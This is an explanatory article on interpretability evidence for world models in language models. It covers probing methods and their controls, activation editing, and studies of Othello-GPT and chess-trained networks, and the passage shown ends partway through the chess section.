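# What internal world-model evidence shows about language model understanding

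## World models, probes and the question of understanding

Large language models are neural networks trained to predict the next word in a text. Training software compares the network's guess with the actual next word and adjusts the network's internal numbers to improve the guess. Training includes no separate information about what the words describe, yet the trained models can answer questions and write working programs. Researchers disagree about whether this involves understanding what the words describe.

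Some of the evidence in that disagreement comes from inside the networks. Researchers have found that the numbers a network computes while processing a text or a game transcript can contain a record of the situation behind it, such as the position on a board or the contents of a box in a story. They commonly call this a world model, meaning that the network internally represents the process or situation behind the data and uses that representation to produce its outputs. Researchers disagree about what else a world model requires, and about whether having one would count as understanding.

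### Two views of next-word prediction

On one view, a next-word predictor can succeed using surface statistics alone. Kenneth Li, in The Gradient's *Do Large Language Models learn world models or just surface statistics?* (2023), describes these as correlations that reflect no causal model of whatever produced the text. Such a network would continue "The capital of France is" with "Paris" because the words often occur together, without representing a country or a city internally. *The Debate Over Understanding in AI's Large Language Models* (Mitchell and Krakauer, 2022) cites Emily Bender and Alexander Koller's 2020 argument that training on text alone teaches a system the form of language but not its meaning. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) compares the sceptic's picture to an extreme case, Ned Block's "Blockhead" (1981), an imaginary machine that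 mimics intelligence by looking up every reply in a gigantic table. Sceptics can accept that a language model is more flexible than a table and still hold that it relies on shallow correlations.

The sceptics can point to real cases. Mitchell and Krakauer describe a test in which a system reads a short argument and picks which of two statements is consistent with it. BERT, an early language model, came close to human performance. Another group then noticed that the presence of certain words, such as "not", helped to predict the right answer. When they altered the test to remove such cues, BERT's performance fell to roughly the level of random guessing. BERT is small and old by present standards, so the result is weak evidence about current systems, but it shows that a high score on a test of understanding can come from a shortcut that the designers never noticed.

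The opposing view is that learning to predict text well pushes a network towards modelling what produces it. *LLMs and World Models, Part 1* (Melanie Mitchell, 2025) quotes OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever, who calls text "a projection of the world" and claims that a network that predicts it accurately learns a compressed, usable representation of that world. The next word often depends on facts that nearby words don't reveal. If a character in a story moves a key from a drawer to a coat pocket and needs it two pages later, a network that has kept track of the key will predict the text better than one that relies on which words tend to go together.

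Mitchell and Krakauer report that in a 2022 survey of 480 natural-language processing researchers, 51% agreed that a model trained only on text could, given enough data and computing power, understand language "in some non-trivial sense". The other 49% disagreed. The question was about what is possible in principle, so the result shows that researchers were divided but is not evidence about whether any particular system understands language.

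Internal models matter to this argument because, on Mitchell and Krakauer's account, human understanding rests on concepts, which they describe as mental models of categories, situations and events that include causal knowledge. If so, whether a language model contains anything similar is partly an empirical question. Answering it would not settle whether it is a category error to say that such a system understands, or whether correlations on a large enough scale might amount to a different, nonhuman form of understanding.

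Test scores alone cannot settle the empirical part of the question. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025), in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?*, point out that a program could predict every position in tic-tac-toe perfectly from a table of move sequences, and that it would be unhelpful to say this program has a model of the game. Because it matters how a system arrives at its answers, researchers have to look inside it.

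### Tokens, layers and activations

A language model works on tokens, which are usually words or pieces of words, though in experiments on games a token can be a single move. The network turns each token into a vector, a list of typically hundreds or thousands of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. In a transformer, the design behind most current language models, each layer computes a result from the vectors at the current and earlier positions and adds it to the current position's vector. This running vector at each token position is called the residual stream. After the last layer, the network converts the final vector into a probability for every possible next token.

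A network's activations are the numbers it computes as it processes an input. Unlike its weights, which stay fixed after training, activations are computed anew for each input. Researchers with access to the network can record activations at any layer and overwrite them during a run, and almost all work in this field relies on these two operations.

### Reading a state with a probe

A probe is a small classifier or regression that researchers train to read a chosen property from a network's activations. Suppose the property is whether a box in a story is empty. The researchers feed the network many stories for which they know the answer, record the activations at one layer, and train the probe to predict the answer from them, keeping the network frozen. They then test the probe on new stories. If it still predicts correctly, the property is decodable from that layer.

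What a probe's success shows about a model depends heavily on how powerful the probe is. For each possible answer, a linear probe computes a weighted sum of the activations, using learned weights, and adds a constant. It then picks the answer with the highest total. A nonlinear probe is a small neural network with at least one layer between its input and output, so it can combine activations in ways that no weighted sum can. Mitchell explains in *LLMs and World Models, Part 2* (2025) that if the activations held only a compressed copy of the input, a strong enough nonlinear probe could recover the input and compute the state itself, so its success would not show that the model had computed the state.

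Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to measure this. A control task keeps the inputs and the possible answers of the real task but replaces the correct answers with arbitrary ones. Their main example was part-of-speech tagging, which assigns each word one of 45 tags such as noun or verb. For every distinct word in the vocabulary they drew a tag at random, and they gave that tag to all occurrences of the word, whatever the sentence. Grammar is no help with such labels, and a probe can learn them only by memorising which word goes with which tag. Hewitt and Liang called the gap between the two accuracies selectivity:

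selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

They tested probes on the first layer of ELMo, a language network from 2018, with these results in per cent:

| Probe | Real task | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Nonlinear, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| Nonlinear, 10 hidden units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The probes perform almost equally well on the real task but differ widely on the control task, whose labels have no linguistic content. The large nonlinear probe reached almost 93% on those labels. The linear probe still reached 71.2% by memorising them, so using a linear probe reduces memorisation but doesn't eliminate it. Comparing performance on the two tasks can also change which layer looks better. Linear probes scored slightly higher on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2 against 96.6), but they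 were more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0), perhaps because word identity is easier to read from the first layer.

The random labels in a control task depend on the word's identity, which activations usually preserve. This weakens the assumption behind control tasks, that only the probe can supply labels the network has never seen. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports a probing method that reached 74.48% on a control task of this kind. Selectivity would have ranked it as the worst probe in the comparison, although the paper's other tests suggested the opposite. Selectivity is better treated as a warning about memorisation than as a measure of how much a network represents.

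State tracking, which means keeping an up-to-date record of a situation as events change it, needs a different control. *Refit the Probe* (2026) reports experiments on small networks that track, for example, how deeply a sequence of brackets is nested. The control probes were trained on the true state sequences, shuffled so that each was paired with the wrong input. On the bracket task, they reached only the accuracy possible from position alone, about 24%, while the real probes reached 100%. Memorisation by the probe does not explain a gap of that size.

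### Floors, ceilings and headroom

A probe can also score well on a network that has learned nothing, because random weights scramble the input without destroying it, and the probe can undo some of the scrambling. Li's essay in The Gradient gives error rates for Othello-GPT, a small transformer trained on transcripts of the board game Othello. Nonlinear probes misclassified 26.2% of squares when the network's weights were random and 1.7% after training. The evidence that training taught the network to represent the board is therefore the drop in error from the random baseline.

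A third problem is that a probe may get the right answer from simpler facts about the input. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) gives a clear example. Its probes predict which internal states from a model's written-out reasoning will succeed when researchers patch them into a run. Early states succeed more often than late ones, so a probe could do well just by detecting a state's position in the reasoning. To test for this, the researchers trained control probes on true labels shuffled among states at the same position. All 50 real probes in the main analysis beat their controls, which means they detected something besides position.

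Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, turns this kind of check into a general scale. The floor is the best score that simple inputs, named in advance, can achieve without the network. The ceiling is the best score that the full input allows anyone to achieve. The distance between them is the headroom, and a probe's result becomes the share of it that the probe recovers:

headroom recovered = (score − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

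In an invented example, a probe for the location of objects in stories scores 0.75. Simple word counts from the same stories already score 0.62, and a perfect score of 1 is possible because the full text determines the answer. The probe therefore achieves 0.13 of a possible 0.38 improvement over the word-count baseline, or about a third. If the baseline were 0.10, the same score of 0.75 would be 72% of the possible improvement.

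For numerical targets Garg defines the floor through variance. With T for the property that the probe should predict and O for the simple inputs,

floor = 1 − E[Var(T | O)] / Var(T)

This is the share of the variation in T that disappears, on average, once O is known. The ceiling is calculated the same way, with the full input in place of O. These scores are R² values, where 1 is perfect prediction and 0 is no better than always guessing the average. For categories such as true and false, Garg uses accuracy instead.

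The correction can change the conclusions drawn from published work. Garg re-examined probes that read a user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status from the activations of Llama-2-Chat. The probes scored between 0.94 and 0.98, but a classifier that saw only short runs of characters and words from the conversations scored between 0.92 and 0.98. The probe results therefore neither establish nor rule out that the model represents its users. Probes for whether a statement is true did much better in a harder test. Probes trained on comparisons of numbers and tested on statements about Spanish–English translation scored 0.97, while the text-only floor was at chance (0.49). They recovered 94% of the headroom between that floor and a perfect score.

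Headroom also changes with the data. Garg trained small transformers to combine the results of simulated scientific studies and then moved them to noisier data. The raw score of one probe dropped from 0.64 to 0.40, but the ceiling also dropped, from 0.82 to 0.47, because the data had become less informative. The share of headroom recovered went from 78% to 82%, so the network was extracting about as much of the available information as before, although the raw score alone would suggest that its representation had deteriorated.

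Garg's paper is a single-author preprint, and its method requires the experimenter to decide what counts as a simple input. This choice matters because a richer set of simple inputs raises the floor. For the published language-model probes, Garg also set the ceiling to 1 where it was unknown, so those percentages are approximate. The direct comparison between a probe and a text-only classifier is still useful and takes little compute.

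### Changing a state and watching the output

A probe may be able to decode a property from a network's activations even if the network doesn't use that property. Li and colleagues give a schematic example in which one half of the activations holds a perfect record of the world, but the later layers read only the other half. A probe would score 100%, even though the record has no effect on the network's output.

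To find out whether the network uses a state, researchers change the activations at some layer so that they encode a different state, let the remaining layers run, and check whether the output changes to match the new state. The Gradient essay illustrates this with a crow outside a window that hears two people call out the moves of a board game and eventually starts calling out legal moves itself. Someone finds birdseed on the windowsill, laid out like the current position. This corresponds to a successful probe, but the crow might not be using the seeds. When someone rearranges them, the crow calls out a move that is legal only in the rearranged position.

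An early example in a real network is the sentiment neuron. In 2017 Alec Radford and colleagues trained a network to predict the next character in Amazon reviews and found a single unit whose activation tracked whether the review was favourable. According to Li and colleagues, the network produced negative continuations when Radford's team fixed the unit's value at zero, and positive ones when they fixed it at one. The direction of the change matters because almost any damage to a network will alter its output somehow.

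Researchers can change a network's activations in several ways. In activation patching, they copy activations from a run on one input into a run on another. In steering, they add a vector, often the difference between the average activations for two classes of input. The main pitfall of both is that an edit can push the network into a state it never enters on its own. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, show how easily this happens. Suppose the natural activations for some class fill a disc of radius r. Combining the horizontal coordinate of the disc's rightmost point with the vertical coordinate of its top point gives a new point r√2 from the centre, outside the disc, although both coordinates came from natural activations. Grant and colleagues also tested three common methods on real models and found that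 all three shifted activations away from their natural distribution.

Such a shift can be harmless. If an edit adds a vector v to the activations h, and the next layer multiplies them by a matrix W for which Wv = 0, then W(h + v) = Wh and nothing downstream changes. But an edit can mislead experimenters if it activates a part of the network that is normally inactive. Grant and colleagues built a small circuit with three units, each of which stays at zero unless its input is positive. The circuit outputs class A when the sum of the units is above zero. On natural class-A inputs, unit 1 or unit 2 becomes active and unit 3 never does. On class-B inputs, all three stay at zero. Adding the average difference between A and B to a class-B input changes the output to A, as intended, but in one of the two cases it does so by activating unit 3. An experimenter who looked only at the output would wrongly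 conclude that the edit had found how the circuit recognises A, even though no natural input activates unit 3. The same kind of edit can also look harmless in one context and change the output in another.

*Causal Abstraction* (2023) also warns that a vector can be useful for steering a model even if the part of the activations it changes would otherwise have the same value for every possible input. In that case, the network cannot be using that part to tell inputs apart.

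One defence is to check whether edits that disturb the activations equally also have equal effects. In *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026), a study of how models state their own confidence, patching at one token position restored 24.3% of the effect, while patching at the next position restored nothing. Activations at both positions were equally close to their normal values, so general disruption cannot explain the difference. Another defence is to choose a better path for the edit. *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (2026) describes moving activations along the curved surface that natural activations occupy, instead of in a straight line through regions they do not occupy. Grant and colleagues caution that staying closer to natural activations lowers the risk of hidden routes but does not eliminate it.

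A failed intervention is also ambiguous. Li and colleagues note that several layers may read a state from the residual stream and write it back, so an edit may have to change more than one layer to be effective.

### How much a world model has to be

The definition that Li, Viégas and Wattenberg propose is deliberately modest. A network has a world model if its computation passes through a representation of the process that generates its data, and if this is not a trivial consequence of the data or the task. Their illustration is a robot vacuum cleaner. The world W is a living room. A camera α turns the room into an image, and the first part of the network, f₁, turns the image into activations. The world model M is a floor plan with the robot's position on it. There are then two ways to get from the room to the floor plan. One is to draw it directly, by some function φ. The other is to take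 the image, run the first part of the network, and read the plan from the activations with a probe g. The definition requires that both give the same result:

φ(W) = g(f₁(α(W)))

Both φ and g must be simple, which for g usually means linear. Otherwise nearly any network would qualify, since a complicated enough g could extract a floor plan from almost anything. In practice the two sides need only agree approximately.

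Further conditions rule out trivial cases. The world model must be "learned", meaning that no equally simple probe could read it from the raw input. This is harder to meet than it sounds, because statistics about which words occur near each other already contain a rough linear model of facts such as which capital belongs to which country. The world model must also be "emergent", meaning that no equally simple function could read it from the output. If a network is trained to report the sentiment of a review, a representation of sentiment in its middle layers fails this condition because the output already gives the sentiment. A world model is "causal" if its state predicts some aspect of the output, as with the sentiment neuron. Li and colleagues do not expect a system like ChatGPT to contain one that determines the output completely. They suspect the best available for general-purpose systems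 is a "local" world model, which holds only for some range of inputs.

In her essays, Mitchell requires more of a world model. It must capture something causal about the world, in abstract or compressed form, and the system must be able to use it without too much work. She borrows a scale from Jacob Andreas, a computer scientist at MIT, which ranks models of the solar system by the questions they can be used to answer. A look-up table holds fixed answers to fixed questions. A map shows which planet is closest to the Sun but not where the planets will be tomorrow. An orrery, a mechanical model with moving planets, can show that, but not what would happen if the Sun were five per cent heavier. Answering that question requires a simulator with the forces built in. Mitchell wrote in 2025 that she knew of little evidence for anything like a simulator in language models.

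The same network can have a world model by one standard and not by the other, even when everyone agrees on the facts. Li and colleagues' definition restricts how the state is read out of the activations, but not how the network computes it. A network could use thousands of narrow rules, each right only in some cases, to produce a board position that a linear probe reads perfectly and later layers use. Li and colleagues would count that as a world model, though one that only partly explains the network's behaviour if the rules sometimes fail. Mitchell would not, and for roughly this reason she does not credit Othello-GPT with a world model, though she accepts that its board representation is causal and relevant to the task.

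Li and colleagues would rather drop the word "understands" altogether, since they think it breeds confusion, and ask only whether a network builds a world model in their sense. That makes the question testable, but it does not answer the people who wanted to know about understanding. Findings about internal models can support four separate claims:

- A state is decodable if a probe can read it from the activations. The claim means little until one has compared the score with control tasks, random networks and simple facts about the input.
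- A state is causally used if changing it changes the output in the way its content predicts. A network may use a state in some situations and ignore it in others.
- A representation is coherent if the network treats all histories that lead to the same state alike, and histories that lead to different states differently. Two routes to the same street corner should leave the same onward routes open. A network can use a decodable state in most cases and still fail this.
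- Having the representation amounts to understanding. No probe or edit measures this directly. It takes a further argument about what understanding requires, and people who accept every experimental result can still disagree about it.

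## Finding and editing the board inside Othello models

The best-known test of the first two of these claims, decodability and causal use, used Othello-GPT. Mitchell, in *LLMs and World Models, Part 2*, describes two studies of this network as perhaps the most widely cited evidence for world models in language models.

In Othello, Black and White take turns placing discs on an 8×8 board that starts with four discs in the centre. A move is legal only if it traps one or more of the opponent's discs in a horizontal, vertical or diagonal line between the new disc and another disc of the player's own colour. The trapped discs then change colour. Discs never leave the board, so a list of moves directly shows which squares are full, but not what colour the discs are, because a disc can flip many times after a player places it.

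A game like Othello suits this research because the world behind the data is just a board. A short program can compute the correct board after any list of moves, so researchers can check a probe's output against it square by square.

### Training on move names alone

*Emergent World Representations* (Li, Hopkins and colleagues, 2022) describes Othello-GPT, an eight-layer network trained on 20 million games of random legal moves. Its vocabulary had 60 tokens, one for each square where a player can place a disc, and each token started as a random vector. Nothing in the input showed a board, named the players or indicated that C4 is next to B4. The network was trained only to predict the next move, and because the moves were random, it had no strategy to learn.

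To test the network, Li and colleagues gave it the beginnings of new games and checked whether its top prediction was a legal move. The prediction was illegal in 0.01% of cases, compared with 93.29% for the same network before training. A version trained on championship games predicted an illegal move 5.17% of the time. The championship collection contained only about 140,000 games, and experts had played them to win, so the comparison doesn't show whether the quantity or the kind of data caused the higher error rate.

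Othello has far too many possible games for the network to memorise them all, but it might have relied on long sequences of moves it had seen in training. To test this, Li and colleagues trained another network on 20 million games, none of which started with C5, one of Black's four possible opening moves. This removed a quarter of all possible games from the training data. The network's top predictions were illegal only 0.02% of the time, so memorised sequences cannot explain its performance. Some of the test positions had probably come up in training, since different orders of moves can lead to the same position, but the network had only ever received moves as input, not positions.

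### Reading the colours of the squares

For each square, Li and colleagues trained a probe to read from the activations whether the square was black, white or empty. Always answering "empty" would be wrong about 53% of the time. The table shows the lowest error that each kind of probe reached at any layer, as a percentage of squares:

| Probe | Untrained network | Trained on championship games | Trained on random games |
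|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 26.7 | 23.6 | 20.4 |
| Nonlinear | 25.4 | 9.4 | 1.7 |

Training barely helped the linear probes, whose error never fell below 20%, but it greatly improved the nonlinear probes. Li and colleagues concluded that the network represents the board, though not in a simple linear form.

This impressed some prominent researchers, but not Mitchell. Her general objection to nonlinear probes applied here because the probe had learned from correct boards and might be working out the colours itself from a compressed list of the moves. The linear probes, which could not have done this, had failed.

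Nonlinear probes on the untrained network's activations still got a quarter of the squares wrong, which is some evidence against her reading. It shows that such a probe can't work out the board from just any scrambled record of the game. But training could still have arranged the moves in a form that is easier for the probe to use, without the network ever computing the board.

### Changing one disc

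Li and colleagues therefore edited the activations to see whether the predictions would change to match. A position from the start of a game shows what should happen. With rows lettered and columns numbered, the game begins with black discs on D4 and E5 and white discs on D5 and E4. Black opens at E3, which traps E4 between E3 and E5 and turns it black. That leaves White with only the disc on D5, and White can play D3 (trapping D4), F3 (trapping E4) or F5 (trapping E5).

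Now suppose that researchers edit the activations so that E4 is white, and leave the other squares as they were. In the diagram, B and W are discs and asterisks mark White's legal moves:

```
   Actual board         Edited board

     2 3 4 5 6            2 3 4 5 6
  C  . . . . .         C  . . * . .
  D  . * B W .         D  . * B W .
  E  . B B B .         E  * B W B *
  F  . * . * .         F  . . . * .
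```

F3 is no longer legal, because no black disc lies between it and D5. The white disc on E4 makes three new moves legal: C4 traps D4, E2 traps E3, and E6 traps E5. D3 and F5 stay legal. If the network uses its record of the board, its predictions should change from D3, F3 and F5 to C4, D3, E2, E6 and F5.

No real game can reach the edited board, which has three black discs and two white. A board with five discs comes after exactly one move, and every opening move leaves four black discs and one white.

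The editing method uses the nonlinear probe as a guide. Applied to this example, it works as follows:

1. The researchers run the game through the first four layers and take the activations x at the latest move.
2. They apply the probe for that layer, which reads E4 as black, and compute a loss L that measures how far its answer is from the desired one, white.
3. They keep the probe fixed and adjust the activations in small steps that reduce the loss, until the probe reads E4 as white.
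4. They let the next layer run. It also takes in the unedited activations at earlier moves, so it partly restores the black disc. They edit its output in the same way, and repeat this up to the last layer.
5. They let the network turn the final activations into predictions and compare these with the legal moves on the edited board.

Each adjustment in the third step has the form

x′ = x − α ∂L/∂x

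where α sets the size of the step. This is the same procedure that normally trains a probe, except that it changes the activations instead of the probe's weights.

Editing five layers, from the fourth to the eighth, gave the best results. Edits to the earliest layers do damage because the network has not yet built a reliable board there. If researchers edit only the last layers, the probe detects the new board, but the network has too little computation left to change its predictions.

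Li and colleagues tested the method on 1,000 positions that legal play can reach and 1,000 that it cannot. If the edited board had N legal moves, they took the network's N most probable moves and counted two kinds of error: illegal moves on this list and legal moves missing from it. Editing the activations reduced the average from 2.68 errors to 0.12 on reachable boards, and from 2.59 to 0.06 on unreachable ones. Each illegal move on the list counts as two errors because it displaces a legal move, so an average of 0.12 means about one illegal move in every 17 boards.

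The unreachable boards are the stronger evidence against Mitchell's reading. No sequence of legal moves leads to them, so if the activations held only a record of moves, it is hard to see why editing the activations would produce the right predictions. General damage from the edit cannot explain the result either, because the new predictions matched the legal moves on a specific board. However, Grant and colleagues' work on interventions shows that a successful edit can still act through a route that natural activations do not use.

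Li and colleagues also used these edits to find which squares affect a prediction. For each square, they flipped the disc in the activations and measured how much the probability of the predicted move changed. In the network trained on random games, the squares with large effects were almost always those that make the move legal. For White's move to D3 in the example, these would be D4, the disc that White traps, and D5, the white disc at the other end of the line. In the network trained on championship games, many other squares also had large effects, as one would expect if its predictions depended on strategy as well as on the rules.

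The maps can understate a square's influence when a move is legal along two lines at once. Flipping a disc in one line then changes little, because the other line still makes the move legal. A small effect therefore doesn't rule out that the network uses that square.

### Mine, yours and empty

The linear probes' failure depended on the labels. In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) trained linear probes on Li and colleagues' network to classify each square as "mine", "yours" or "empty" instead of black, white or empty. A disc is "mine" if it belongs to the player whose turn it is. In the example, White is about to move, so D5 is "mine" and the four black discs are "yours". After White moves, black discs are "mine" and white discs are "yours".

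Linear probes reached at most 75.0% accuracy with colour labels. With the new labels, their accuracy rose from 90.9% at the earliest layer to 99.6% near the end of the network, higher than the 98.7% that nonlinear probes achieved on colours.

A little algebra shows why the labels make such a difference. For a square with a disc on it, let m be +1 if the disc is mine and −1 if it is yours. Let t be +1 if Black is to move and −1 if White is. If +1 also stands for a black disc and −1 for a white one, the colour of the disc is

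colour = m × t

Suppose the activations contain m and t, each along its own direction. A linear probe can read either one, but it can only compute weighted sums, and no weighted sum of m and t equals their product. A nonlinear probe can compute the product, which explains why nonlinear probes could read the colours from a network that stores the board linearly.

The coding is natural because the same network has to predict moves for both players. Hazineh, Zhang and Chiu (2023), in *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers*, point out that whether a move is legal depends only on which discs belong to the player to move and which to the opponent. On every turn, an empty square is legal if a line of the opponent's discs runs from it to one of the mover's. A network that stored colours would need separate versions of this rule for Black and White, or some way of switching between them.

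Players normally alternate turns, so whether a move's number is odd or even shows who played it. A transformer uses attention heads to bring in information from earlier positions. Nanda and colleagues found that some heads in Othello-GPT attended only to every other move, and so to one player's moves. The alternation breaks when a player has no legal move and must pass, and the transcripts do not mark passes. In Garg's tests of the same network, 99.94% of top predictions were legal overall, but only 98.67% of those made after a pass were.

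Linear directions also make editing much simpler. Nanda and colleagues skipped the repeated adjustments and added a single vector to the activations at each layer:

x′ = x + αp

Here p is the probe's direction for the desired label and α sets the strength of the edit. To turn E4 white in the example, one adds the direction for "E4 is mine", because White is to move. On 1,000 test cases, these edits left an average of 0.10 errors, compared with 2.72 without an edit and 0.12 with the older method. Nanda and colleagues also erased discs by adding the "empty" direction for the disc's square, which left an average of 0.02 errors.

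They found another set of directions that mark which discs have just flipped. When they subtracted the direction for one of those discs, the network's predictions moved towards those expected for a board on which the disc had not flipped, and the average error fell from 1.69 to 0.49. This edit is less precise than editing the disc's colour, but it shows that the network makes some use of the latest flips as well as the current board state.

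These results made Mitchell reconsider. The objection that the probe, rather than the network, computes the board doesn't apply to a linear probe that reads almost the whole board correctly. She and several collaborators then tried to disprove Nanda and colleagues' claims, and failed. Her remaining doubt is about how the network computes the board.

### How much of the score depends on flips

A probe can get many squares right without any information about flips, because the moves show where the discs are and who placed them. In October 2026 Garg reanalysed the Othello probes, using the floors and headroom described earlier, to find out how much of their accuracy the moves alone could explain.

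Garg calculated three accuracy floors from increasingly detailed summaries of the moves. The simplest summary included only the square's position and the number of moves so far, and it gave 62% accuracy. Adding information about the last few moves raised this to 66%. Adding which player had placed a disc on the square, and how long ago, raised it to 80%. This last summary was enough to draw the board as it would look if discs never flipped. After Black opens at E3, for example, that board would still have a white disc on E4, which the move flips to black in a real game. The ceiling is 100%, because the full list of moves determines the board.

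| Probe | Accuracy | Most detailed floor | Headroom recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, black/white/empty | 74% | 80% | −30% |
| Nonlinear, black/white/empty | 89% | 80% | 45% |
| Linear, mine/yours/empty | 99% | 81% | 92% |

The linear colour probe scored well above chance but below the floor, so its accuracy is not evidence that the network computes flips. The linear mine/yours probe recovered 92% of the headroom above the floor, which required information about flips that the network had worked out from the moves.

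The figure for the nonlinear probe is probably too low. Garg trained the probes on about 4,700 positions per square, fewer than the original studies used. Li and colleagues' nonlinear probe, tested on different positions, got 98.3% of squares right, which would be more than 90% of the gap between the same floor and a perfect score. The figures also depend on the choice of floor. A summary that estimated flips with a few rough rules would score higher than 80%, and all three probes would then recover less of the remaining gap.

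### Where the network uses its board

Hazineh and colleagues trained their own eight-layer network and confirmed the main result. Their linear probes reached 99.5% accuracy with mine/yours labels and about 75% with colour labels. They then tested where in the network and when in the game an edit changes the predictions.

They took a position with two possible next moves and compared the network's predictions after each. They then edited the activations after one move to encode the board that the other would have produced. If the network used the board at that layer, its predictions should come to resemble those it makes after the other move. Averaged over 50 games, the edits worked best in the middle layers and early in the game. In the last two layers, probes could still decode the board with close to their highest accuracy, but edits had no effect on the predictions, so the network apparently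 no longer uses the board there.

Hazineh and colleagues also trained smaller networks. One with a single layer and a single attention head still made legal predictions about 95% of the time, and a linear probe could read much of the board from it. Editing that board did not change the predictions in the expected way, partly because only the final conversion into move probabilities comes after the single layer. But it also means that the small network predicts mostly legal moves without first building a board that later layers use. A network with four layers and one head behaved much like the eight-layer network.

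The evidence about late positions is mixed. Hazineh and colleagues suggest that the network may rely on surface statistics alone towards the end of a game, because few possible continuations remain. Consistent with this, Nanda and colleagues compared the earliest layer at which the probes read all 64 squares correctly with the earliest layer whose activations gave all the legal moves, and found that from around move 30 the legal moves often appeared in an earlier layer than the complete board. The network may be able to find the legal moves by a simpler route when few empty squares are left and most of them are legal.

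Yet when Nanda and colleagues edited the board in 1,000 late positions, the average error was only 0.11, about the same as in their other tests. They edited every layer, whereas Hazineh and colleagues edited one layer at a time, and a single edit may be too weak to change the network's prediction late in the game. The network could also use both the board and a simpler method to make the same predictions. In either case, successful edits don't show that the network depends on the board alone.

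### Comparing seven language models

*Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (Yuan and Søgaard, 2025) extended the training experiment to seven existing language models, including GPT-2, T5, Llama-2 and Mistral. With the full set of random games, fewer than 0.1% of each model's top predictions were illegal, so learning the rules from transcripts does not depend on one particular design. But it does take a lot of data, since GPT-2 still made illegal predictions 10.4% of the time after 2 million games. Models first trained on ordinary language were often worse at the game than models trained from scratch.

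Yuan and Søgaard's main claim is that the models achieve up to 99% accuracy in "unsupervised grounding", which they consider much stronger evidence for a world model than the earlier probes. Despite its name, the procedure compares two models with each other, not a model with a board. It learns a linear map from one model's final-layer activations on Othello games to the other's.

"Unsupervised" means that the training doesn't use data on which vectors come from the same point in the same game. Instead, a classifier learns to distinguish mapped vectors from the other model's own, and the training adjusts the map until the classifier can't tell them apart. A further step matches similar vectors and refines the map. The score is the cosine similarity, which measures how closely the mapped vectors point in the same direction as their counterparts. It ranges from 72.6% to 97.2% in the paper's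 results table.

High scores show that different models arrange Othello games in similar ways. A shared representation of the board could cause this, but so could anything else the models have in common, such as a record of how far the game has progressed. The calculation doesn't use board positions. The models compared were also trained on only 20,000 games, and those trained on random games still made illegal predictions 24% to 38% of the time. The result is therefore weaker evidence for an internal board than the linear probes and edits, which compare the network with actual positions.

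### Structure shared between squares

A linear probe for the whole board consists of 192 directions, one for each of three labels on each of 64 squares. Nothing in the probe connects "D4 is mine" with "D5 is mine", or with "D4 is empty". A person who knows the game would treat squares and colours as separate concepts and could combine any square with any colour.

Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg (2026), in *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions*, designed a probe that has to work in this way. It learns one vector r for each square and one vector f for each label, which all squares share. A linear map turns the network's activations into a matrix B, which records the binding, that is, which label goes with which square. The score for square s having label c is

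score(s, c) = rₛᵀ B f꜀

and the probe chooses the label with the highest score. This probe read the board with 99% accuracy using 56,582 adjustable numbers, compared with 98,304 for the linear probes.

Separating squares from labels captures something specific about how the 192 directions relate to each other, so the reduction in size is not just due to some unrelated overlap among them. Lee and colleagues tested this by compressing the linear probes to the same size with a standard method that uses any overlap it can find. The compressed probes reached only 85% accuracy.

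The vectors for the squares also reflected the layout of the board, which never appeared in the network's input. Lee and colleagues found that about 60% of the squares whose vectors were most similar to a given square's were its neighbours on the board. But the probe learned from real boards, where adjacent squares tend to have related colours, so some of this geometry could come from the probe's training. To measure this, they trained a control probe that read the same boards from random codes instead of the network's activations. The distance between two squares in rows and columns explained 54% of the variation in similarity for the real probe, 24% for this control, and 3% for a second control trained on boards with randomly chosen colours. The statistics of real boards therefore explain part of the geometry, and the network's activations add to it.

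Edits based on the new probe left almost no errors, even when they changed several squares at once. Lee and colleagues tried many combinations of edit strengths on each test board, so these results probably show the method at its best. Edits with ordinary linear directions did about equally well under the same conditions, so the edits don't show which description is closer to how the network works. Lee and colleagues do not claim that Othello-GPT itself stores squares and colours separately.

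## Chess, mazes and computer programs

The Othello results cover only one game, and the clearest of them come from a network trained on random moves. Researchers have looked for similar internal states in networks trained on chess, mazes and computer programs. Chess adds different kinds of pieces and millions of games between real players. Mazes test whether a network can build a map from a scattered list, and programs test whether it can follow the effects of instructions.

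### Asking a chess model where the pieces are

Before Othello-GPT, Toshniwal, Wiseman and colleagues (2021), in *Chess as a Testbed for Language Model State Tracking*, found a way to test board tracking without a probe. They trained networks on games in a notation that gives only each move's starting and ending squares, so f1b5 moves the piece on f1 to b5. Each square is a separate token, so researchers can give the network a move's starting square and have it predict the ending square.

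Suppose the network receives the moves e2e4 e7e5 g1f3 b8c6 d2d4 h7h6, followed by f1. White's bishop on f1 can legally move to e2, d3, c4, b5 or a6. If the network predicts g2, it has probably failed to track the pawn there. If it predicts g1, it is probably not treating the piece as a bishop, since bishops only move diagonally.

A destination depends on strategy as well as on the position. To test location more directly, Toshniwal and colleagues trained other networks on games in which some moves, chosen at random, also included a letter for the type of piece. After the same six moves, the letter N (for knight) should lead to f3 or b1, where White's knights are. The table shows the percentage of correct answers in positions at least 51 moves into games that the networks had not seen:

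| Training games | Legal destination, piece that moved in the real game | Legal destination, any movable piece | Location of the piece type that moved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15,000 | 74.0 | 65.5 | 91.3 |
| 50,000 | 92.9 | 85.8 | 98.2 |
| 200,000 | 97.7 | 91.9 | 100.0 |

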